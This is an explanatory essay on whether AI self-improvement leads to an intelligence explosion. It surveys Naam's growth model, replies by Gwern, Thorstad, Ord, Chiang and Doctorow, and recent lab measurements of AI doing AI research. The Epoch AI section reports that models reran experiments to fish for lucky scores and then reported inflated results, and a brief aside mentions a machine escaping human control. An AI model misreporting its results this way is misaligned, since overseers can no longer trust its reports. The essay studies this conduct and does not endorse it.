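Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless creating intelligence scales "linearly or very close to linearly". His conclusion depends heavily on what counts as "very close". At *p* = 1.1, each percentage gain is smaller than the last, as he said, but the process levels off only at 2,048 times the research ability of the team that started it. The tenth machine is already 108 times as capable as the team, so the shrinking percentage gains would do little to reassure people. Even the ceiling of 4 is high by ordinary standards, since it means four times the ability of a whole research team.

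So the dispute is largely about the value of *p*, which Naam didn't measure. He took *p* = 2 by analogy with chemistry, where the fastest approximate methods for simulating molecules need about four times the computing power for a system twice the size. It isn't clear why designing minds should have the same exponent as simulating molecules. He also thought the difficulty might well grow exponentially, which would make self-improvement even harder, but he based this on analogy with other problems too.

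The model leaves out some things that would help the machine. Naam acknowledged one omission, the faster chips that the rest of the world keeps producing, though he did count any chips the machine designs for itself. He also gave each generation a fixed amount of computing. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, thought the model's conclusion depended mostly on this assumption. Gwern suggested asking instead how much computing each further doubling takes.

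In Naam's model, a mind of intelligence *I* needs *I*^(*p* − 1) standard allotments of time to build one twice as good. With *p* = 2, the machine stuck at 4 can therefore build an 8 if it is given four allotments, and the 8 can build a 16 in eight. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so intelligence grows steadily with no ceiling. An owner who doesn't want to wait can buy more chips. The ceiling therefore came from Naam's accounting rather than the difficulty of the problem, but his rejection of the hard takeoff still holds at *p* = 2 because steady growth is not a runaway.

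### Hard problems and good-enough answers

Naam's favourite example of a hard problem was computational chemistry. Researchers began working on it in the 1950s, and a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power now than it did then. Yet in 2014 they still struggled to predict how proteins fold, how drugs behave in the body, or what properties a new material would have. Modelling atoms exactly requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which takes so much computation that almost nobody tries it for more than a few electrons. Approximate methods run faster but can give wrong answers. Naam thought this was an important caveat to the idea of an AI building its own successor.

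Protein folding turned out to be an unlucky example. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a deep-learning system from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most proteins in the field's blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. It had learned regularities from well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had already worked out, which let it predict a protein's shape almost directly from its sequence, without solving the Schrödinger equation. Solving the problem exactly is as hard as it was in 2014, but for many purposes biologists no longer need to.

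Gwern's first objection to Naam generalises this. When computer scientists prove that a problem is intractable, they usually mean that no known method finds the perfect answer quickly in the worst case, which people rarely need. Naam had cited the standard example, the travelling salesman problem, as exponentially hard. It asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Researchers have nevertheless found the shortest route for a case with 85,900 cities. By 2007 they also had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most about 0.05% longer than the shortest.

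AlphaFold also shows a limit to this reply. It learned from known protein structures, which had taken decades of laboratory work that cleverness could not have replaced. An AI designing a better AI has no archive of minds more intelligent than itself to learn from. It has to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and these require time and chips.

Gwern's second objection is that small advantages can have large consequences, so diminishing returns in ability need not mean diminishing returns in power. Going by their ratings, the chess program Komodo in 2016 would have scored an average of about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, which gives it about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. A company that makes slightly better decisions than its rivals every day for ten years gets a similar benefit. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and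 Gwern supposes that each extra neuron helped less than the one before, yet people, unlike cats, have remade the planet.

Gwern also complained that Naam had set the wrong test. Neither Good nor Vinge required intelligence to grow forever. Whether self-improvement stops matters less than where it stops, because a machine could escape human control before reaching any limit.

This argument works against anyone who thinks complexity theory rules out superhuman machines, but Naam didn't think that. He was arguing about how fast machines could improve themselves. Gwern gives reasons to doubt Naam's limits but offers no alternative estimate. The comparison with animals is especially weak on speed, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce their intelligence.

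### A thousand ideas, twelve hours each

Hertling agreed with Naam that there would be no hard takeoff, and added a reason that has held up better than the arithmetic. He imagined that the first human-level AI needs 10,000 computers to run. It tests 1,000 ideas for improving itself, and each takes ten hours of training, an hour of assessment and an hour of checking that nothing else got worse. One round of improvements therefore takes 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years. The AI can't speed this up by testing many ideas at once, because it already uses every available computer.

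Hertling disagreed about what happens next. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, an AI that needs 10,000 computers today will need about 100 in ten years and only one in twenty years. The same 10,000 computers could then run 10,000 copies, or run one copy 10,000 times as fast. Hertling compared this with chess, where there may be a few thousand very strong human players but millions of computers that can run a stronger program. He thought a civilisation of fast, numerous, differently motivated minds would produce an unknowable future even if none of the copies was cleverer than the original, and that this was "very much a singularity".

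Hertling assumed that running an AI takes as much hardware as making one. This is wrong for large language models, in a way that helps his case. Training a leading model occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, but running one copy takes only a small number. A laboratory can therefore run many copies the day training finishes instead of waiting twenty years. However, those copies have to share the chips with the experiments that would improve them, so there is still a queue for testing.

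### Intel and other superhuman minds

Naam also argued that corporations are already superhuman intelligences, and that they work hard at making themselves more intelligent.

Naam chose Intel as the clearest case of self-improvement. It used the combined brainpower of tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. It also wrote better design software, which ran on the new chips and helped to produce the next ones. This feedback loop had run for decades and helped to drive Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip at regular intervals, but the time between doublings stayed roughly constant. Naam thought the first machine more intelligent than a person would be in a much weaker position than Intel, because it would not come close to matching the tens or hundreds of thousands of people whose work had gone into it.

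The comparison doesn't fit his own model well. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially, and in the model that happens only when *p* is 1. If chip design had been as hard as Naam thought intelligence was, and Intel had kept the same staff, Intel's progress should have slowed. It kept going because Intel and the rest of the industry kept adding people and money, which the model holds fixed.

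Each generation of Intel's chips sped up the design software, but the engineers who used it still thought at the same speed, took years to train, and could not be copied. The believers' claim is about what happens when a machine replaces the engineers too. Intel's history is a good guide to feedback loops that include people, but a much poorer one to the kind the believers describe.

### Do good ideas get harder to find?

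The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest academic version of Naam's case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may come close to the human level, and he questions only the growth that is supposed to follow. That growth would make machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and Thorstad thinks a claim that strong needs correspondingly strong evidence.

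Thorstad's best argument is that research resembles fishing in a pond that is never restocked, because the easy discoveries are made first and the remaining ones are harder. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Moore's law is the most relevant example because Naam used it too. Thorstad cites economists who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The doublings continued only because the industry put in far more labour and capital. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this, because easy discoveries become scarce no matter who does the research.

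These figures are evidence for Naam's assumption that *p* is greater than 1, at least in chip design. But extra researchers did compensate there for more than forty years, and adding researchers is far slower and more expensive than copying software.

Bottlenecks are a different problem. If a machine can speed up only the steps that take nine-tenths of a process's time, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. A capable AI may design an algorithm in a few minutes, but somebody still has to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity. Thorstad argues that a single step that is hard to speed up is enough to hold up the rest. A tenfold speed-up would still be extraordinary, but he is arguing against predictions of a much larger one.

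Thorstad also examines the two best-known philosophical defences of the explosion. David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent systems, and pointed to the gap between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person could have designed. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Bostrom proposed that the rate of improvement equals the design effort applied divided by the difficulty of making progress. He got an explosion by supposing that difficulty falls as the machine gets more intelligent. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite in 18. But he supported the falling difficulty with Moore's law, assuming that the effort behind it had been roughly constant, when it had grown enormously.

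Thorstad's warning about extending curves is more persuasive now, in 2026, than when he wrote it. A well-known 1960 model of world population fitted the past so well that it was projected forward, and it reached infinity this year. The actual population is a little over eight billion.

### How short can a generation get?

Once the assumptions are clear, mathematics can show whether growth reaches infinity, only accelerates or levels off. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, worked out the conditions in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Most recent models start from an equation in which the machines' capability, *A*, grows at the rate *k* × *A*^*r*. Growth is slower than exponential if *r* is less than 1 and exponential if *r* equals 1. If *r* is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity on a definite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

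Naam's model can be put in this form if each machine builds on its predecessor's design instead of starting from scratch. The total work needed to reach capability *A* is then *A*^*p*, and the machines do that work at a rate proportional to *A*, so *r* = 2 − *p*. With his *p* = 2, *r* is zero and growth is again steady. At *p* = 1.5, capability grows with the square of time, and it runs away to infinity only if *p* is below 1. The economists' models give the same answer in other terms. Doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, and progress accelerates if the extra researchers outweigh the growing scarcity of ideas. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reported evidence suggesting that they could.

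Ord's main point is that these equations leave out how long each round of self-improvement takes. An AI has to finish designing, training and testing its successor before the successor can start work, and the time this takes is called the generation time. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, such as a month, at most twelve generations fit into a year. Each one adds a finite amount of capability, so capability can't become infinite in that time, however large the steps are.

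The result can be infinite only if the generations shorten so quickly that their total length stays finite. Generations of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on meet this condition because they add up to one year, but generations of a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on do not, because their total grows without limit. When the condition holds, even small improvements are enough, as long as their sum would eventually exceed any fixed amount.

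Naam's hard takeoff, in which generations end up shorter than a microsecond, is therefore a fair description of what a literal singularity requires. He and Ord both reject it, Naam because he thought the improvements would become too small, and Ord because he thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall anywhere near zero. Some parts of the loop, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds, but they soon stop helping if the model stays the same. A new way of training a model takes months, and a new way of printing chips can take decades.

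An old toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how progress at Intel could run away if AI did all the work of keeping Moore's law going. Each time chips doubled in speed, the AI would work twice as fast, and the next doubling would take half as long. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and the speed would become infinite by the end of the fourth year. In reality, each doubling takes more work than the last, and a factory needs a minimum amount of time to produce a new kind of chip, however fast its designers think.

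The growth can still be fast. If capability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of its own capability, the sequence runs 2, 6, 42, 1,806, which is much faster than exponential growth but never infinite. Ord now regards this kind of growth as the default form of an intelligence explosion. He finds it plausible that progress will start on the present exponential trend at human speed, accelerate as AI takes over the work, settle into a faster exponential when generations can't get any shorter, and finally level off. Naam also expected progress to level off, so they differ mainly over what happens before then. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into each year, and he thinks that could be dangerous enough.

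He also weakens one of Thorstad's arguments, that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. The rating scale is logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. The same chess programs therefore improved linearly in rating but exponentially in their odds of winning, and both are reasonable measures. There is no agreed scale for intelligence in general, so it is hard to say what Naam's "twice as intelligent" means or how to measure *p*.

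### What the laboratories have measured

In 2014 nobody could test any of this, because no AI did AI research. Several organisations have since published measurements, and the results for single tasks differ from those for whole research projects.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI released on November 18, 2026, estimated how often the company's agents completed tasks from its researchers without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. They did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, contrasted this with their failure on 75% of complex tasks in inference coding, which means writing the software that serves a model to its users. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day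 at list prices, about four times the August figure, and the heaviest users used as much as $23,000.

A doubling in seven months is fast, but the 46% is a share of the tasks researchers delegate, not of all their work. They delegate tasks they think an agent might manage and do the rest themselves. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks gives a rough upper limit on the speedup. If agents did 46% of all the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.85 times as fast. OpenAI itself had cautioned in September that overall progress was probably slower than its metrics implied.

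Google judges its models against two thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for accelerating it. The forecaster FutureSearch notes that Google lists both as not reached by its Gemini 4 Argon model. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30% chance that Google will report crossing one of them by late 2027.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether a model could produce a new idea and make it work. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, compared two models' work with a recent human invention, a training technique in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. They gave each model, neither of which had seen the technique, 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and told it to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after the researchers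 accounted for its method slowing down training and excluded gains that came from outside the rules. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

Both models reported inflated results after rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Naam had worried in 2014 that an AI that relied on approximate answers might be misled by a wrong one. In this case, the models produced the misleading answers themselves, and a person had to check everything. A laboratory that let such a system build its successor unsupervised could spend a whole generation pursuing improvements that were due to chance.

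Newer models did better, partly because their training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique from memory, and still fell short of the original. The models evidently have trouble both thinking of a research idea and carrying it out. The test was also severe. It covered a single invention, which the researchers chose because it had worked, and most human teams trying to invent a training technique would not match it either.

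*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which researchers gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the paper's original authors to judge the output. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both results.

All these studies describe machines that are good at well-defined pieces of research and poor at the whole, but improving quickly. None gives a value for *p*, and Ord doubts that such measurements could settle whether growth runs away. That depends on how the feedback behaves over its entire course, so a few years of rising or falling returns are only weak evidence about the rest. Measurement is also becoming more difficult. In November the evaluation group METR reviewed the capabilities of public models that would speed up AI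 research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Ord suggests that governments could require the leading laboratories to report how long each generation takes, especially for the two main stages of training.

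## Does the case for an intelligence explosion rest on a definition?

Sterling complained in his 2004 talk that believers in the singularity never say what they mean by intelligence. He called this "sci-fi handwaving" around a "magic term", and warned that anyone who fails to define their terms can easily "divide by zero and reach infinite exponential speed". He also thought clever people liked the idea because it implied that they would be "godlike" if they had more of the intelligence they already had.

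The joke refers to a schoolroom trick, a proof that 1 equals 2 in which every line looks sound but one divides both sides by zero. In Good's argument, the step to check is the last one. By definition, his ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can. But those machines can be counted on to design still better ones only if "better" means better at designing machines, since a machine might beat its designer at chess or law and be no better at design. Naam avoided this problem by defining intelligence as the ability to do AI research. If each machine is also the best its designer could build, and a more able designer can always improve on a less able one's best, then every machine is more intelligent than the one before. But this only ranks the machines and doesn't show how much each one improves. In Naam's main example, the machines kept improving in this way without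 their intelligence ever reaching 4.

How far the sequence goes depends on how quickly design gets harder, which no definition can settle. Sterling was therefore right that the infinity can't come from the definition. But he went too far if he meant that the whole idea is confused, because models with properly defined terms produce runaway growth under some assumptions and bounded growth under others.

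### Chiang and the ontological argument

Chiang made a longer version of the complaint in his 2021 *New Yorker* essay. This account of the essay is second-hand, drawn mainly from published replies and an interview. Olsen quotes his conclusion that the more we examine the argument's hidden assumptions, "the less plausible the idea of an intelligence explosion becomes". He seems to object to the explosion rather than to machine minds. In March 2021, the journalist Ezra Klein asked him when a program would be responsible for its own actions. He answered that this was "a very long ways from us right now", according to the transcript in *Ted Chiang's interesting thoughts about AI* (2021).

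Chiang compared Good's reasoning to the ontological argument for the existence of God. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury defined God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. A God who existed only in the mind would be less great than one who also existed in reality, so Anselm concluded that God exists. Most philosophers think the argument is flawed, because we shouldn't be able to learn what exists from a definition alone. Good also starts by defining a kind of supreme being, the ultraintelligent machine. He ranks it on a scale of intelligence that he leaves vague, and draws the sweeping conclusion that it would set off an intelligence explosion.

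The comparison is unfair to Good in one respect, because he never claimed that his definition proved the machine would exist, and he gave separate reasons for thinking that somebody would build one. The comparison works better against his claim that the machine would set off an intelligence explosion. The monk Gaunilo replied to Anselm that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island, and one can parody Good's argument in the same way. An ultrateacher would be someone who far surpasses everyone at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so an ultrateacher could train better teachers than anyone else can, and they could train better ones again. Nobody expects a teaching explosion, because pupils have limited time and mental capacity. So the form of Good's argument isn't enough to establish its conclusion, and anyone who accepts the argument needs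 some fact about machines that makes them unlike pupils.

None of this shows that an explosion won't happen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) responds to an earlier essay against the idea by the software engineer François Chollet. It argues that even if an explosion is impossible, people should reject invalid arguments for that conclusion. For the same reason, Chiang's other arguments need checking one by one.

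### An I.Q. of 300

Chiang saw no reason to think that intelligence works the way believers in an intelligence explosion say it does. He asked readers to imagine a person with an I.Q. of 300, who on that view should be able to work out how to raise someone else's I.Q. from 300 to 350. People have long tried to make one another smarter, and no such chain of increases has ever started.

*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a point-by-point reply by a self-described non-expert, objects to the size of the step. A teacher at 300 might well fail to produce a pupil at 350, but a pupil at 301 is easier to imagine, and fifty such steps would reach 350. The argument works only if the steps don't shrink. If the first pupil gains one point and each later pupil gains half as much as the one before, the fiftieth is still below 302.

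I.Q. is also a strange unit for the argument. Test designers set the average at 100 and usually count 15 points as one standard deviation, so only about one person in eight billion should score above 195. Nobody has an I.Q. of 300, and no test shows what such a person could do. Chiang and his critic were both counting increases in a range where scores have no meaning, which was more or less Sterling's complaint. The reply includes the concession that no AI researcher believes a single number captures intelligence.

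In *Raising an AI Teenager*, a chapter for a book on Chiang's philosophy, Stinson accepts that the argument has the form of an induction, in which each step justifies the next. She compares it to a slippery slope argument, which works only if every step holds. Her main objection is that skills don't improve together. She cites a study of people in which openness, conscientiousness and introversion were the traits most closely associated with programming ability. She thinks it implausible that a machine that got better at programming would also get better at persuading people or running a supply chain.

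That is a good objection to a machine that takes over the world single-handed. It is weaker against an explosion confined to AI research, which needs only the skills that AI research uses. Her evidence about human programmers also has little bearing on machines, though the very uneven abilities of today's agents fit her view.

### Turning a knob without understanding it

Chiang also doubted the chain because, according to the same reply, he thought believers were assuming that a mind contains hidden "intelligence knobs" that somebody could find and turn without understanding how the mind works. The reply argues that machines do have such a knob, computing power. A developer can train a larger network on more chips, whereas a person can't attach a second brain to their own.

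The teaching parody lacked this fact about machines. Training adjusts a neural network's numbers automatically, so a developer with more computing power can use a bigger network, more examples or both without working out what the numbers should be. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text fell by about 11% each time they used ten times as much computation. They could forecast the improvement without knowing what the network had learned or how it worked. Developers can also use more computation after training, by letting a model work on a problem for longer or by running many copies of it.

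At that rate, a hundred times as much computing lowers the error by only 21%. Stinson, writing when GPT-4 was a leading model, thought that experiments ten or a hundred times larger might cost too much, and that the field was perhaps close to its limits on both money and data. Anthropic's record share offering shows that she underestimated how much money the field could raise.

People can make a machine smarter by giving it more computing power, so the claim that they must understand intelligence before they can increase it is wrong. But the machine isn't making itself smarter when people buy the chips and decide to start the training, and Chiang's title, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter," claims only that computers won't do it themselves.

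### The compiler that stops

His example of a program working on itself was a compiler, the software that translates what programmers write into instructions a processor can run. Suppose programmers write a new compiler that produces faster programs, and use the old one to translate it. The new compiler works correctly but runs slowly, because the old one translated it. If it then translates its own source code, it produces a fast version of itself. A third round produces exactly the same program as the second, so the compiler has nothing more to gain after improving itself once. The developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, compare the results of these two rounds to check that nothing has gone wrong.

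*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* calls this "quite a good analogy" but draws a different lesson from it. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that a doctored compiler could insert a back door into other programs and into every later copy of itself, even after someone had cleaned up its source code. The reply argues that people can't realistically work out everything such a program does. This is a serious warning for anyone who lets an AI build its successor, but it doesn't answer Chiang's question of whether the successor would be any better.

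In Chiang's example, the third round adds nothing because nobody has changed the compiler's source code. AI researchers do make such changes when they think of new training methods and test whether they help. An AI that could do this would be more like the people who wrote the compiler than like the compiler itself. Chiang's example does apply to a machine that only runs a fixed procedure on itself, but *Until Its Time Comes*, another reply from 2021, says that no AI researcher is trying to build one. It also says that Chiang mistook a science fiction cliché for a research programme.

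### Every possible task

Someone writing a compiler knows what counts as a good result, but someone writing a general AI doesn't know what inputs to expect or what a correct response will look like. Chiang thought it hard to improve a program when "you have no idea what you're optimizing for", and he suspected that this limits how general any intelligence can become.

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a related result, that no search method beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem. For example, if every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, even the cleverest predictor of coin tosses is right only half the time. But the problems that people and machines face are a tiny, very orderly selection of the possible ones. Human brains do well on a great many of these problems, so the theorem can't put the limit on intelligence below the human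 level, and it doesn't put it just above that level either.

The first reply makes the same point and suggests that the limit could lie "a few orders of magnitude above human intelligence". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, but the reply had already denied that any single number measures intelligence, so it isn't clear what is being multiplied. Its more modest claim is sound, since the human level is the product of one species' history and there is no reason to expect a general limit to fall there.

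Deep learning also avoided part of the difficulty that Chiang described. *Until Its Time Comes* points out that programmers specify exactly what a neural network optimises, which for a language model is at first just predicting the next piece of text. The ability to translate, program and do much else turned out to help with prediction, so models acquired abilities that developers hadn't specified.

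### A hundred years in a room

Chiang's strongest argument has less to do with definitions. He accepted that recursive self-improvement happens, but "at the level of human civilization as a whole". Scientists build on one another's work, and no individual, however clever, gets far alone. *Until Its Time Comes* reports his example of the Manhattan Project, which drew on the populations of the United States and Europe. It mostly agrees with him, but argues that AI is developing along with civilisation rather than separately from it.

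Chiang also imagined an AI as capable as an average programmer, running for a year at a hundred times human speed. He compared this to locking somebody in a room for a hundred years with a programming assignment, and he didn't think speed alone would let it accomplish much.

In September 2026 OpenAI ran something of almost exactly that size. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked for about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. A single agent would have needed about a hundred years to work that many hours. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about ninety years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down. The agents proved that it can by showing that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can develop a vortex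 whose speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

But these agents did not work in isolation, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). They could read a stored copy of the internet and run code, and they sent one another 2.7 million messages. OpenAI's staff split them into groups and gave the groups different versions of the question. About 100 agents had already solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in some 50 hours, so the staff gave the others that solution and moved agents over from other Millennium problems. Later the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the rest. They also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model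 during the run.

The agents also had human mathematics to start from. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the line of attack to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who had built singular flows by combining an infinite series of well-behaved layers. By 2023 they had a version for fluids without viscosity, but the outside force it needed was too irregular to count for the prize. The remaining step was to find a cascade of layers that kept the force smooth. OpenAI began its run after hearing rumours about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were using AI to pursue the same approach. How much OpenAI knew about their work is in dispute. But Scientific American reports OpenAI's account that the agents solved the problem for fluids without viscosity by totally different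 means from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's.

All of this fits Chiang's description of how knowledge grows. A large population divided up the work, shared its results and built on what earlier people had found. But it undermines the reassurance many readers would take from his description, that progress which needs a civilisation sounds slow and no company could have a civilisation to itself. OpenAI assembled a population the size of a small town and had its answer within four days. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics research, put the computing cost at several million dollars, and the company said a customer would have paid $15 million. This looks very much like the "human cognition becoming industrialized" that Sterling told his audience in 2004 he did worry about.

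### Teams that forget, and teams that don't

A large number of agents is not enough to make a civilisation. In August 2026 Anthropic set dozens of agents to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together well. After the company moved them to a shared platform designed by researchers at Columbia University, they finished the proof in 11 days. The platform kept a map of which theorems depended on which, so that agents could see what to prove next, and it let them search for results that others had finished. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, only the platform changed, while the agents and the underlying model stayed the same. This is a fairly direct test of Chiang's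 idea, because the same agents succeeded only when they had better institutions.

Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, did a still larger job in October when it formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and ended up with 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents followed the original human proof, using a plan from the staff. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors. The work went beyond transcription, since it exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record that somebody had to resolve and produced one new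 result in group theory.

Neither OpenAI's agents nor Axiom's made themselves more intelligent. The better model that OpenAI brought in during its run came from training already under way. Mathematics also suits such teams unusually well, because Lean can check immediately whether an agent's proof is valid. AI research has no equivalent, which is partly why the models that Epoch AI tested could report inflated results. So these projects show that a company can set up the kind of collective that Chiang thought necessary for self-improvement, but not that such a collective can improve AI as well as it proves theorems.

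They also leave open how long the collective will need people. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced in November a library of about 16 million lines, based on a 7,500-page human reference work on algebraic geometry. Both researchers and agents can use the library in new proofs, and knowledge stored in this form can accumulate even if nobody reads it. Two weeks after the announcement, Landymore (2026) reported in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the Toughest Math Problems* that mathematicians were still unpacking the Navier–Stokes proof and found it nearly incomprehensible. Other agents can still build on the proof.

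For now the teams still depend on ideas that people publish, and their success may reduce the supply. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Live Science, warned that even a rumour about someone's work can now set off a huge AI effort to get the result first, and that this may push researchers to stop sharing promising directions. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their ideas. If others keep theirs private, the next 10,000 agents will have to do more of the groundwork themselves, which would be a much harder test of Chiang's claim than the Navier–Stokes run was.

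## Can better machine learning lead to general intelligence?

Chiang doubted that computers would make themselves smarter, while Doctorow doubted that the AI people were building could become generally intelligent at all, no matter who improved it. He first raised this doubt in "Full Employment", his July 2020 column for *Locus*, which is mostly about jobs and climate change. Doctorow thought that moving coastal cities inland and caring for displaced people would take 200 to 300 years of work, so even a general AI that appeared tomorrow would leave nobody unemployed. But he opened the column by comparing machine learning to horse-breeding, which could go on forever without producing an internal combustion engine. He explained the comparison in November.

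### Correlations without a theory

Doctorow wrote that machine learning finds correlations in data without a theory of what causes them, so "it can't know when it's making a mistake". He argued that all the leading definitions of intelligence include comprehension, and that finding correlations doesn't lead to comprehension, though the results sometimes come close to it. He concluded that no series of small improvements in machine learning will add up to what people mean by artificial intelligence.

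In one of his examples, a doorbell camera finds a face in melting snow and alerts the owner to a stranger. Its software has learned which shapes go with the label "face", but it has no concept of eyes and noses. In another, police find more crime in Black neighbourhoods because they stop and search more people there. A program that learns from the arrest records cannot detect that the searches produced the pattern.

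A third example from Doctorow counts against his own argument. Physicists had modelled the spread of coronavirus at a college, and cases soon far exceeded their worst case. Doctorow suggested this was because they had left out the possibility that students would get drunk at parties. But the physicists were people who presumably understood what a student party is and left it out anyway.

The argument depends on the premise that finding correlations can't lead to comprehension. Doctorow's examples show only that the systems of 2020 often lacked comprehension, and the rest of his case for the premise consists of comparisons. He could have used some mathematics. Suppose that two events, *A* and *B*, tend to happen together. A model in which *A* causes *B* gives the probability of both as P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*). A model in which *B* causes *A* gives it as P(*B*) × P(*A* given *B*). The products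 are always equal, so you can't determine which model is right from how often *A* and *B* occur together, however much data you have.

Arrest records have a similar problem. Suppose 5% of people in each of two neighbourhoods carry something illegal, and the police search 100 people in one and 500 in the other. They will make about 5 arrests in the first and 25 in the second. Someone who sees only the arrests can't distinguish this from a fivefold difference in crime.

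But this limit applies to any learner that has only this kind of evidence. A criminologist with only arrest totals would have the same problem until she looked up the number of searches or persuaded the police to change where they search. Language models have learned from many accounts of how criminologists do this, and AI agents can run their own experiments, at least on a computer. Doctorow thought that the only way to find out whether a wink was flirtation or dust in the eye was to ask, which a chatbot can do.

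### Horses and pistons

Doctorow's two comparisons lead to different predictions. A successful horse breeder gets a faster horse, but that horse is no closer to being an engine. If machine learning resembles breeding, it should produce better and better detectors of faces and spam but nothing like a general mind.

In November he compared machine learning to hammering metal instead. People understood pistons long before anyone built an internal combustion engine. A very good blacksmith could hammer out something close to a working piston if he threw away the many that were the wrong size. But the resulting engine would be "halting and unreliable", and making it reliable would require replacing hammering with casting and machining. If this comparison holds, machine learning might do nearly everything a mind does, but never dependably.

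Horse-breeding was a poor choice of comparison because natural selection also works by accumulating small inherited changes, and it turned animals that understood nothing into the people who built engines. One reader of the November column answered that "we're breeding machine intelligence". The futurist Tom Cheesewright, responding to the July column in *A race between the four horsemen*, didn't think a general AI was close either, but he was more open to the idea that existing systems could evolve into one.

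The November column also moves between conclusions that need separate evidence. Doctorow starts with general AI, argues about comprehension, and ends by calling it wishful thinking that consciousness will "fall out" of better statistics. Capability can be judged by what a machine does. Comprehension depends partly on how the machine does it, since a student can pass an exam by memorising the answers. Consciousness is a separate question, since a machine might conceivably understand number theory without feeling anything.

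### From the machine to the boss

Five years later, Doctorow's focus had shifted more than his views had. On December 4, 2025, he gave a lecture at the University of Washington, and he posted the text on his site, Pluralistic, as *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*. In his summary for the lecture announcement, the University of Washington's *Neuroscience, AI, and Society* (2025), he argued that AI isn't good enough to do people's jobs, but that the companies selling it can still persuade managers to fire their staff and use it instead. He warned critics not to confuse these two claims, because doing so helps the companies sell AI.

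Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble* explains the title. Doctorow calls a person helped by a machine a centaur, such as a driver with a car or a writer with autocomplete. A reverse centaur is a person serving as "a squishy meat appendage for an uncaring machine". The same software can produce either. Doctorow said he would welcome a hospital that gave its radiologists a second opinion from an AI and let them take longer over their scans. He objected to one that fired nine out of ten radiologists and made the last one approve the AI's readings at high speed and take the blame when it missed a tumour.

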